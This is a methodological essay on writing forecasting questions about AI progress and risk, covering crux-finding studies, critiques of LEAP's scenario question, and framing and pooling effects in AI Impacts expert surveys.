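Designers who write their own code should check the base of the logarithm. The forum post on conditional forecasting labels its program's output as bits, but the program uses base 10 instead of base 2, so its figures are too small by a factor of 3.3. Percent-of-maximum figures are unaffected as long as the score and the maximum use the same base.

VOD and expected information can rank the same questions very differently. If Ann and Ben both gave the crux 50%, its outcome could not favour either one's forecast, so the expected information about whose view predicts better would be zero. Their forecasts of catastrophe might still converge after they saw the outcome. Ann might also give 90% and Ben 30% to a forecast about chip sales that both consider unrelated to catastrophe. The result would help to show whose picture of the industry was more accurate,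 but would leave their catastrophe forecasts at 25% and 1%. A panel should choose questions by expected information if it wants to compare track records, and by VOD if it wants to narrow a disagreement about a distant outcome.

### Interviews as a source of questions

McCaslin and colleagues tested whether experts can supply better questions than the ones already popular on forecasting websites. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interview lasted about an hour and began with the person's probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely to happen by a nearby date, often 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee picked the best one, gave a new probability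 assuming it had happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates. The resulting diagram of events and updated probabilities is a "conditional tree". The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the highest-value questions.

Staff turned the notes into 75 forecasting questions. Interviewees tended to propose dramatic events with low probabilities despite the 10% rule, so staff loosened thresholds and dropped conditions that made an answer too predictable.

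Eight superforecasters then rated all 75 questions, spending about one minute on each. The researchers used these ratings, along with colleagues' guesses about what experts would say, to choose a shorter list, and asked the same eight people to spend about 20 minutes on each question. After a supplementary survey, they compared 13 interview questions with ten from Metaculus and Manifold, which they had picked mainly for their number of users. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website ones (p = 0.025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

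The ninefold difference is between two small numbers. The average near-term interview question scored 1.2% of the maximum. The highest-rated question of all, on whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without the world responding effectively, scored 6.3%. The website questions were also easy to beat, because users had chosen them for being interesting and not for any bearing on extinction, including one about AI-made movies.

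Single raters moved the averages a great deal. The best near-term question asked whether AI systems would shut many people out of their money, elections, housing or the internet by 2030, and it averaged 3.6% of the maximum. One forecaster's rating was 25%, based on a 0.5% chance of the event and a rise in extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that person, the question's average would be about 0.5%, and the overall near-term average would fall from 1.2% to roughly 0.8%, still several times the website figure. So the broad result seems fairly safe, but the ranking of individual questions does not. No two questions on the shorter list differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons.

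Eleven experts, who gave extinction a 17% chance on average, rated the same list, though only four to six of them saw each question. Their most informative question was whether, by 2070, there would still be no AI system that was both generally capable and demonstrably aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend. Its value was 14.7% of the maximum for the experts and 0.4% for the superforecasters. On average, the experts thought the absence of such a system would make extinction more likely, while the superforecasters thought it would make extinction less likely, probably because they took it to mean that nobody had built a generally capable system at all.

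Questions resolving by 2030 were much less informative to experts (0.6% of the maximum) than later ones (5.9%), which is a problem for a panel that wants answers soon. The difference was one of the few to reach statistical significance (p = 0.043).

The colleagues' guesses about which near-term questions experts would value correlated negatively with the experts' ratings. The experts' second-ranked question for 2030 was whether AI would autonomously buy more than $1 million of goods or services a year, which was on the list only because the researchers had drawn it at random from the bottom half. A designer shouldn't rely on guesses about what the other side finds informative, even after dozens of conversations with them.

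The study also gives a rough idea of how much strong questions overlap. The four that the superforecasters rated most informative would separately multiply their probability of extinction by averages of 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. The product is over 1,400, which is impossible for people who start near 1%. When seven of the superforecasters worked through all sixteen combinations of the four outcomes, the combination in which all four happened multiplied their risk by 10.7. Outliers in the separate averages explain some of the difference, but the exercise shows that an organiser can go badly wrong by treating related questions as independent. The exercise was also laborious, and a fifth question would have doubled the number of combinations to 32.

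### Two camps and their best crux

Interviews find what would change one person's mind. To find the cruxes of a disagreement, the Institute brought the opponents together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree settle in advance what evidence would change their minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the tournament before it, neither side materially changed the other's views.

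The 22 participants formed two camps of eleven. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and their median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1%. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others, and their median was 25%. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, such as a population below one million for a million years.

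For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two sides read, argued on a forum and met in pairs for video calls, about 35 of which had a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Everyone spent ten minutes forecasting each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of the best four.

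At the end, the two camps' medians were 0.12% and 20%. Several people attributed their shifts to outside events, since GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to respond. Misunderstanding was not an obvious cause of the remaining gap, because each camp could summarise the other's arguments much as the other did.

The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether, before 2030, METR or a similar group would find that an AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory. A no would reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without those abilities appearing. Learning the answer would shrink the expected gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by 5.35%. This gap is the difference between their probabilities, without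 the logarithms in the VOD formula above.

Some questions did somewhat better for individuals. At least half the people in each camp had a question worth 5–10% as much to them as an oracle, though mostly not the same one. The concerned group's questions were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes, though they come up often in the wider debate.

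One of the most informative cruxes for each camp was whether its own peers would change their minds. This is reasonable, because a colleague's change of mind is a sign that something happened. But it makes a poor panel question because it doesn't specify what would have to happen.

The near-term questions were so weak partly because a sceptic's low starting probability limits how much they can expect to update. Someone whose probability is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to it ever rising above 1%. Much of the disagreement was also about a future too distant for a panel to wait for. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. The two groups' probabilities of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were close, at 40% for the concerned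 and 30% for the sceptics.

The participants may also have missed better questions, as Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge when they invite readers to find better ones. The study also didn't ask for forecasts conditional on several cruxes at once, so a set of cruxes might close more of the gap than the best one alone. The 5% figure is best read as what 22 motivated people managed in two months with one question at a time.

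### Predicted updates and real ones

Both studies rely on people's predictions of how their own views would change. Nobody has yet checked these predictions against what the same people believe after the events, because the earliest of the main questions resolve in 2030. There is reason to doubt them. Between July 2023 and the following spring, two of the superforecasters in the interview study raised their probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. This raised the group's average from 0.25% to 0.94%, a larger change than most of the cruxes were expected to cause. It is unclear whether the news or the exercise itself caused the change.

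The wording of a question can even change the direction of an update. In the interview study, experts thought extinction about twice as likely if AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why such a warning wouldn't make the world more careful. The Institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that the concerned camp in the adversarial collaboration expected a series of deadly AI disasters to lower the risk, mostly because the world would become more careful.

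Academic experience with adversarial collaborations isn't encouraging either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave an answer that amounted to "it's complicated".

McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying their forecasters again once the 2030 questions resolve. A designer could check sooner whether people update as they predicted by including a few cruxes that resolve within a year. The designer would record the predicted updates, then ask the same people again within days of each answer, before other news can change their forecasts. If Ann said that a yes would take her from 25% to 40%, but she still says 25% after a yes, the designer should give less weight to her other predicted updates when choosing the next set of questions.

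## Writing the set of scenarios

Organisers also ask panels about whole futures made up of many events. LEAP asked a prominent question of this kind in its first survey, in the summer of 2025. Murphy and colleagues described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one as the best match for actual progress. In December 2030 the Forecasting Research Institute plans to show the panel the same descriptions and count the votes.

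| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take an experienced person eight hours | Almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize quality |
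| Research | Good literature reviews, but people make nearly all the breakthroughs | Rapid but incremental advances, with automated laboratories | Years of work in days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people and without help | Do so in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |

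The average expert expected 28% of panelists to choose "slow" and 23% to choose "rapid", which leaves about half for "moderate". These became the most disputed figures in the report, and the dispute illustrates the decisions involved in writing a set of scenarios.

### How many scenarios to offer

More scenarios cover more possibilities but take longer to read. LEAP's question filled three and a half pages with only three scenarios. Connacher Murphy, the paper's first author, defended the short list by saying that a longer one would tire respondents and lower the quality of their answers.

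Government bodies have used longer lists. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) has four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five, grouped by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. Both sets are meant for planning, so the scenarios need only be plausible and different enough to test a policy. But if a panel's respondents must divide 100% among the scenarios, every possible future has to belong to exactly one of them.

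An odd number of scenarios also creates a middle option, which a set of four avoids. LEAP's text introduced its middle scenario as a "middle-of-the-road future", which makes it an easy choice for someone who has skimmed the descriptions.

The number of scenarios the designer chooses will affect the answers. In 2005 the psychologist Craig Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen argued that people asked to spread probability over a list start with equal shares and then adjust too little towards what they believe. They called the result partition dependence, because the answers depend on how the designer divides the possibilities. The bias was smaller among people who knew the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

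The effect can be large. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, ending in a branch for all other problems. People put 7.8% of failures in that last branch. The researchers gave another group the diagram without three of its main branches. Going by the first group's answers, the last branch should have received 46.8%, but this group gave it only 14%.

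A simple model of the bias treats each answer as a mixture of belief and equal shares:

answer = (1 − k) × belief + k × (1 / number of options)

Suppose k is 0.3 and an expert thinks there is a 40% chance of "slow" progress or slower, a 45% chance of "moderate" and a 15% chance of "rapid". With three options, the expert's answers are 38%, 41.5% and 20.5%. If the designer splits the lowest option into "slow" and "stalled", those two together get 43% and "rapid" drops to 18%, although the expert's beliefs have not changed.

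Adding a missing scenario fills a gap in the set, but it also changes how the possibilities are divided, and any division affects the answers. The designer can measure this effect by giving each half of the panel a different division. For quantities, the designer can avoid it by asking for percentiles on a continuous scale.

### What the lowest scenario assumes

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that LEAP's slowest scenario already required substantial AI progress. It included AI that could do half of all day-long freelance software jobs, songs as good as a major label's, and robots that load dishwashers. Bouchard thought respondents would take this scenario as the least that could reasonably happen because it was the lowest option, and proposed adding a lower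 one in which AI stagnates or improves only modestly.

Murphy replied that respondents only had to say which scenario would match best, so a world with less progress than "slow" still counted as "slow". The question was not meant to capture extreme possibilities, and other questions in the same survey covered a wider range. One asked for the probability that AI's impact by 2040 would reach each of six levels, from that of a leading brand of windshield wipers to that of the rise of humans.

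This reply is logically correct, but the 28% is still hard to interpret. Someone who expects a stall and someone who expects dishwashing robots by 2030 would both predict many votes for "slow", despite their very different views of AI. Murphy and colleagues conflated these views in the summary of the report's first release, where they described the slow scenario as one in which progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels". Bouchard wanted the scenario to describe such a plateau, but the version respondents read did not.

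Some parts of the slow scenario were more demanding than others. Bouchard personally gave its capabilities well under a 0.1% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, mainly because of the robots. The median forecast on the website Metaculus was mid-2032 for a reliable, general household robot, and an optimistic Morgan Stanley analyst expected a general-purpose humanoid for chores around 2035. Both forecasts are for more capable robots than LEAP's, which is slow, needs occasional help and works in only some homes, so they don't support a probability as low as Bouchard's.

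The software part of the slow scenario looked much easier within a year. METR measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model completed tasks of just over three hours with 80% success. The median superforecaster in LEAP's eighth survey, which closed that month, expected eight hours by 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The slow scenario required success on only about half of eight-hour software jobs by 2030.

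People also disagree about what AI can already do. Murphy said some respondents thought AI had achieved the slow scenario in 2025. Another forum user, tobycrisford, found this astonishing and suggested defining "slow" as no significant improvement on 2025, with a separate question about what AI can do now. Murphy's team had tried versions with a section on current capabilities but was wary of making the survey longer.

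The OECD's lowest scenario is closer to what the critics wanted. As the newspaper The Northlines summarises it, the most advanced systems stay roughly as capable as they are now. AI can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but it is unreliable and needs a lot of human help. A panel could use this as its bottom option if the organiser listed what the best systems could do on the day of the survey. Without that list, respondents would judge the scenario against different ideas of what AI can currently do.

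### How much to put in each scenario

Each LEAP scenario combines about ten features, from customer service to factory work. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reused the descriptions and grouped the features under five headings: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. If progress under each heading can be slow, moderate or rapid, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and the question describes three of them.

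Suppose that by 2030 no freelancer can outperform AI at software, but no robot can load a dishwasher. One panelist might call this "rapid" because software matters most to the economy. Another might average the two and choose "moderate". LEAP told respondents that they might expect different speeds in different areas and should choose the best overall match, but it didn't say how to weigh the areas. The vote would then reflect which areas panelists thought important as well as what had happened.

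The detail can also make a scenario seem more probable. People sometimes judge a combination of events more likely than one of its parts, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, although the combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations, which made the less likely scenario easier to believe.

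A related bias appears when a description lists what it already includes. In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which holds that people judge an event's probability by how much evidence its description brings to mind, so spelling out the event's parts makes it seem more probable. They asked people for the probability that a randomly chosen American death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%.

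LEAP's rapid scenario includes a single AI agent that writes a prize-worthy novel, turns it into a film, negotiates the contracts and runs the marketing. This detail is memorable but adds little information about how fast AI has progressed. It is unclear whether it raised the answers, because a vivid list can make a future easier to imagine, while an outlandish item can make readers dismiss it. The two experiments show that detail changes the probabilities people give, which is reason enough to remove any detail that doesn't help define the scenario.

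The features that remain are easier to forecast one at a time. Karger and colleagues, for example, also asked about a household robot that could do at least four of five chores as well as the median human and with more than 99% reliability. An expert who expects fast progress in software but slow progress in robotics needs two questions to express that view.

### Keeping capability apart from adoption

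LEAP told respondents to consider what AI would be able to do, not how widely people would use it. It counted a capability only if AI could match a 2025 professional's reliability for no more than that professional's pay. This was a good way to separate rival views, because Narayanan and Kapoor can accept rapid growth in capabilities while expecting slow effects on the economy. They would have no clear answer to a scenario that mixed the two.

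Some of the wording again blurred the distinction between what AI can do and how much people use it. In the slow scenario, writers "enjoy a small productivity boost", which depends on whether they use the tools. People also still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs, which could be because AI can't make them or because laboratories haven't let it try. In the moderate scenario, a company can replace nearly all its customer service staff if its customers don't object in principle. A respondent who expected capable AI and cautious institutions would agree with parts of both scenarios.

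Planners often want to cover adoption too, and they can add it as a separate question. The UK government lists adoption as a distinct uncertainty, alongside labour displacement and global cooperation. In the OECD's stall scenario, the use of existing AI can likewise keep spreading after capabilities have stopped improving.

### Best match and probability

A scenario can be the best match for the future without coming true in full. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will do everything in the "rapid" description, and a further 18% chance that it will fall short in places but still come closer to "rapid" than to "moderate". The expert's probability that "rapid" will be the best match is then 23%, even though they think the full description has a 5% chance of coming true.

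The Institute's announcement said that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a rapid scenario in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and independently develops new cures for cancer. Bouchard pointed out that respondents had never given those achievements a 23% chance. The figure was the chance that the rapid scenario would best match actual progress, and Murphy agreed to add the "best matching" qualification.

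Designers can ask which scenario will best match events or how likely a description is to come true in full, but they have to report which question they asked. The first has the advantage that some scenario is always the best match. The second produces a number that is easier to interpret, but for a ten-part description the probability would be tiny and the panel would learn little from it. A series of rising thresholds on one capability avoids the problem because the highest threshold AI has reached is a matter of fact, and each threshold has its own probability.

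### Forecasting a vote

The third criticism was that LEAP had asked respondents to predict the share of the panel that would choose each scenario, but the report presented the shares as probabilities. Bouchard compared this with an election forecast, where predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

In December 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the same forum, separated three questions that the report had run together:

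- What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- What is the probability that "rapid" will win the panel's vote?
- What share of the panel will vote "rapid"?

LEAP asked for the vote share, but a footnote in the report described the question as being about probabilities, and the main text treated the answers as beliefs about progress itself.

Even a perfect reasoner would answer them differently. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress had been rapid, and with 20% probability if it had not. The probability that "rapid" wins the vote is then:

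0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%

The extra 13 points come from the expert's doubts about the panel. The panel doesn't have to be biased for this to happen, because the answer would still be 28% if the panel had a 10% chance of error in either case.

For the vote share, titotal imagined a panel of 57 in which 49 members would vote "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 if it were not. The best answer depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, which titotal says LEAP uses, it is the average:

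0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 ≈ 21.3 votes, or 37% of the panel

The post gives 20 votes and 35%. Under absolute error, the best answer is the median, which is 13 votes or 23%, but the post gives 11 votes and 20%. Its figures are close to what the rates in the earlier example would produce (90% and 20% of 57 people), so titotal may have mixed up the two examples. The argument still holds despite the error. The corrected 23% matches the expert's belief only by coincidence, since under absolute error anyone who thought rapid progress less than 50% likely would also answer 13 votes.

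The same arithmetic can be run backwards from LEAP's published 23%, but the result depends on the vote shares respondents expected, which can't be worked out from the 23% alone. Suppose all respondents answered optimally under squared error. If they expected 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" in a rapid world and 20% otherwise, their average probability of rapid progress was only 4%. If they expected 10% instead of 20%, it was 16%, and if they expected a unanimous and correct panel, it was 23%.

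Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 51% chance that Iceland's Eyjafjallajökull will erupt again by 2050, and is asked what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that it has. Under squared error, the best answer is 51%, because the experts will be unanimous either way and the expected share therefore equals the probability. Bouchard, who offered this case as a counterexample, argued that the forecaster should answer 100%. The report's reading of vote shares as probabilities works for volcanoes but fails for AI scenarios, because the panel will certainly be divided.

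Few respondents can have done any of this arithmetic, and some misread the question, as one superforecaster, David Mathers, said publicly. The instructions may have contributed, because the request for the panel's votes was followed by a request to "select which scenario, in sum, you feel best represents your views". It is therefore unknown how many respondents answered each of the three questions.

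#### The replies and the correction

Murphy at first defended reporting the answers as probabilities. The Institute wanted a question it could score. Nobody can objectively score a belief about whether progress was "rapid", but a forecast of how a panel will vote can be scored because the vote produces a definite answer. Ezra Karger, the paper's corresponding author, added that a panel's collective judgment deserves more trust than one person's. Even if a panelist will call progress rapid whatever happens, his forecast of his peers' votes is still useful, and a researcher can reward him for getting it right.

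titotal replied that the organiser can't separate Bob's opinion of AI from his opinion of the panel using one answer. Someone who is 50% sure of rapid progress and trusts the panel gives the same answer as someone who thinks the panel votes at random. To tell them apart, the organiser also has to ask for each person's own belief about AI progress.

By December 2, 2025, the Institute had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the point had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that the other results stood. The corrected sentence can still mislead, because the version that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted on his blog follows "rapid" with the same list of Pulitzer-worthy novels and cures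 for cancer, and a panelist could vote "rapid" in a world without either.

#### How much the format mattered

Karger and colleagues used the same three scenarios in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. For each scenario, they asked for the probability that a panel of experts would choose it most often at the end of 2030. This probability is closer to the respondent's own belief in the scenario than a predicted vote share is, because dissenting votes don't affect the result as long as the largest group chooses correctly. Suppose 60% of the panel would vote "rapid" in a rapid world, while in any other world 20% would vote "rapid" and the rest would choose the correct scenario. An expert who thinks a rapid world is 23% likely would predict an average vote share of 29% for "rapid", but would give it a 23% chance of winning.

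The question is still about a panel, but the paper calls the answers each respondent's subjective probability that the world will end up in each scenario, and says that the average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% probability. Bouchard and titotal had criticised this habit, and it continued after the correction.

LEAP ran an abridged version of the same survey in February 2026, and the paper's comparison with it gives a rough check on the size of the format effect. The table shows the median answer in each survey, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

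| | Karger and colleagues | LEAP, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: slow | 30% (18–60) | 24% (12–31) |
| Experts: moderate | 50% (30–60) | 50% (40–60) |
| Experts: rapid | 10% (5–20) | 20% (10–30) |
| Superforecasters: rapid | 10% (5–15) | 15% (10–28) |
| Public: rapid | 19% (5–25) | 20% (15–29) |

Experts in LEAP gave the "rapid" scenario twice as much probability as experts in Karger and colleagues' survey. Karger and colleagues suggest this is because the surveys reached different people at different times. Economists made up 57% of their experts and 23% of LEAP's. The share of economists can't be the whole explanation, though, because LEAP's economists also gave a median of 20%, against 10% for economists in the other survey. LEAP's February survey was a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' survey, so it may have used the same wording. If it did, format would explain none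 of the gap.

LEAP's original vote-share question and the later survey's question certainly differed in format, so their answers can be compared. Experts' average for "rapid" was 22% in the preliminary results from the original survey, while in the later survey economists averaged 14% and AI experts 16%. The arithmetic predicts a higher average for the vote-share question, since dissenting votes push up the expected share of an unlikely scenario. But the respondents were different people, the later survey came months afterwards, and Karger and colleagues showed its respondents the earlier averages before they answered, which could have pulled their answers towards 22%. Attributing the gap of six to eight points to the format would require an experiment that gave each wording to a random half of one panel.

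#### When a vote is worth using

Panel votes suit questions for which no statistical office will ever publish a figure. METR needed a measure of AI progress that would capture improvements made after a model's main training, so in a pilot with the Institute it relied on how a hypothetical expert panel would judge the models' relative economic value. LEAP's eighth survey asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the median expert gave 80%. This wording improves on the 2025 scenario question because it names a threshold and asks for a probability, so respondents can't confuse the share of votes with the chance of an outcome.

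The question should also tell respondents which panel's votes they are forecasting. In 2025, LEAP told respondents that 40% of the panel were computer scientists and 10% economists, and promised to recruit a panel with that composition if the membership changed significantly. Among the experts who took part in the first three surveys, 22% were computer scientists and 20% economists. The difference may change little, because the two professions' forecasts are similar.

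If a panel assembled to represent rival views votes on a question's outcome, people who disagree about what AI can do today will probably disagree about what it can do in 2030, and each view will get votes roughly in proportion to its seats. LEAP's panelists would also have a stake in the vote, since they forecast the result and could win prizes for accuracy. One vote among hundreds can hardly change the result, but one in a panel of twenty could. Outside judges avoid both problems if both sides agree to the organiser's choice. For a question about self-driving taxis, LEAP already planned to consult at least three outside experts if companies published no usable data.

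### LEAP's question rewritten

The version below keeps LEAP's thresholds for software and robots where possible, and is worded as the Institute might have asked it in 2025.

> Consider only what AI systems will be able to do on December 31, 2030, at least as reliably as a 2025 professional and for no more than that professional's pay. Ignore how widely people use them.
>
> Software ladder
> - Level 0: AI has not reached level 1.
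> - Level 1: AI can complete at least half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours.
> - Level 2: AI can complete at least 95% of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person up to five days.
> - Level 3: AI can also do every freelance software job at least as well as the best human freelancer.
>
> Household robot ladder
> - Level 0: Robots have not reached level 1.
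> - Level 1: A robot can make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, with occasional human help.
> - Level 2: A robot can do this in any American home, without help and as fast as most people.
> - Level 3: A robot can do this in any home in the world, without help and faster than most people.
>
> (a) For each ladder, what probability do you give to each level being the highest that AI will have reached? The four answers must add up to 100%.
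>
> (b) In January 2031, a panel of 25 judges who took no part in this survey will study the published evidence and vote on the highest level reached. For each ladder, what probability do you give to each level receiving the most votes?

The reliability and pay conditions need one exception, for level 1 of the robot ladder, because a robot that needs help has no professional equivalent. The organiser would instead set a success rate and a maximum price for that level.

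| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Two ladders replace three stories | A respondent can expect fast progress in software and slow progress in robotics, and nobody has to decide how to weigh one against the other |
| Level 0 | People who expect a stall have an answer of their own |
| Numbers replace "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" | The labels suggested which future was normal |
| No songs, novels or holiday bookings | They lengthened the question and made the scenarios more vivid without making them easier to judge |
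| No mention of writers' productivity or who makes breakthroughs | Those depend partly on adoption |
| "Highest level reached" replaces "best match" | Each level states a fact that can be true or false, so its probability means what it appears to mean |
| Part (a) asks for the respondent's own probability | The organiser no longer has to infer a belief from a forecast of a vote |
| Part (b) asks which level will get the most votes | It can be scored, and dissenting judges distort it less than they distort a vote share |
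| Judges come from outside the panel | They have no forecast to defend |

Part (b) resembles one of titotal's suggestions. Another suggestion was to ask what percentage of the panel would agree with the respondent if progress turned out to be rapid. That would measure trust in the judges directly, but it would add to the sixteen numbers respondents already have to give. An organiser short of time could give part (a) to everyone and part (b) to a random half.

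Panelists will give the fourth option on each ladder some probability simply because it is listed, for the reason Fox and Clemen gave. The ladders go out of date at different speeds. A panel meeting in late 2026 should start the software ladder at what the best systems can do on the day of the survey and add longer jobs above it, while the robot ladder could stay much as it is.

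## Testing whether the wording drives the answers

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its content. Designers rarely spot one by rereading a draft, because they already know what the question is supposed to mean. A better method is to give different versions to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers, as AI Impacts has done in its surveys since 2016.

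The dates forecast in those surveys are now mainly of historical interest. The ones below come from 2023 or earlier, and AI Impacts published its 2024 round in September 2026 with "sooner than we thought" in the title. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months almost everyone, including AI experts, had expected slower progress than occurred. The gaps between answers to different versions of a question have been more stable. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, and the same gaps appeared in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

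### Two formats and two milestones

The surveys ask when AI will reach two very similar milestones. The first is when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second is when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions tell respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

Each question also comes in two formats. Half the respondents, chosen at random, get "fixed probabilities" and say how many years it will take until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half get "fixed years" and give the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. For tasks, the longest period is 40 years instead of 50, because an early survey used 40 by mistake and the researchers kept it for consistency. Each respondent has the same format throughout.

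Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw median answers from 2023:

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
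| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

Answers in the two formats are points on the same curve, so they should agree. For tasks, the median respondent given fixed probabilities expected a 50% chance in 20 years. The median respondent given fixed years put the chance at 30% in 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap after fitting curves to everyone's answers and averaging them, with a 50% chance after 17 years in one format and 34 in the other.

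A possible reason is that sceptics can express their view more easily when the question fixes the years. Someone who thinks machines will never do every job can then write 0% three times, and at least 15% of respondents gave the occupations milestone no chance within 50 years. With fixed probabilities, the same person has to name a year by which the milestone is 90% likely. Some refused and wrote "never" or "infinity", which the analysts recorded as 100 million years, but others probably wrote a large number that they didn't believe. If this is right, the format changes sceptics' answers more than optimists' answers.

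The milestones differ even more. Within 20 years, the median chance was 30% for every task and 2% for every occupation. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations ought to be no later than the date for tasks. In three surveys, the pooled date for an even chance was much later:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
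| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the tasks and occupations questions get different answers. Only the tasks question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the occupations question, respondents also consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job they think will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem further away. When the team tested its questions, it also seemed possible that some respondents might read "occupations" to include physical work, or to require that employers adopt the machines.

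That last reading could widen the gap between rival views on a panel. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, so people who share their view and misread the occupations question this way would give very late dates. People who expect an abrupt takeoff might give similar dates whichever way they read it.

### How the analysis changes the headline

The way the organiser analyses the answers can change a result as much as the wording does. Each respondent gives three points, so the analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then pool the curves. Grace and colleagues used gamma distributions, which have only two adjustable parameters and so usually can't pass through all three points. In one case, a respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the probability on the fitted curve was 99.98%. Adamczewski refitted the answers with curves that match all three points exactly,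 and the pooled forecast barely changed.

The method of pooling answers mattered much more. Suppose five people give a milestone chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 90% by a certain year. The mean is about 28% and the median is 5%. Many of the answers about occupations were lopsided in this way. For 2040 and 2060, most respondents' curves showed very low probabilities and a minority showed high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the curves clustered near 0% and near 100%, so a mean of 50% would describe almost nobody's view.

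Adamczewski took medians instead of means and gave equal weight to the answers about tasks and occupations. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey can therefore produce a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116. Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that the median was an improvement on the mean, and advised reporting two points on the curve, such as 2048 and 2103, instead of a single year.

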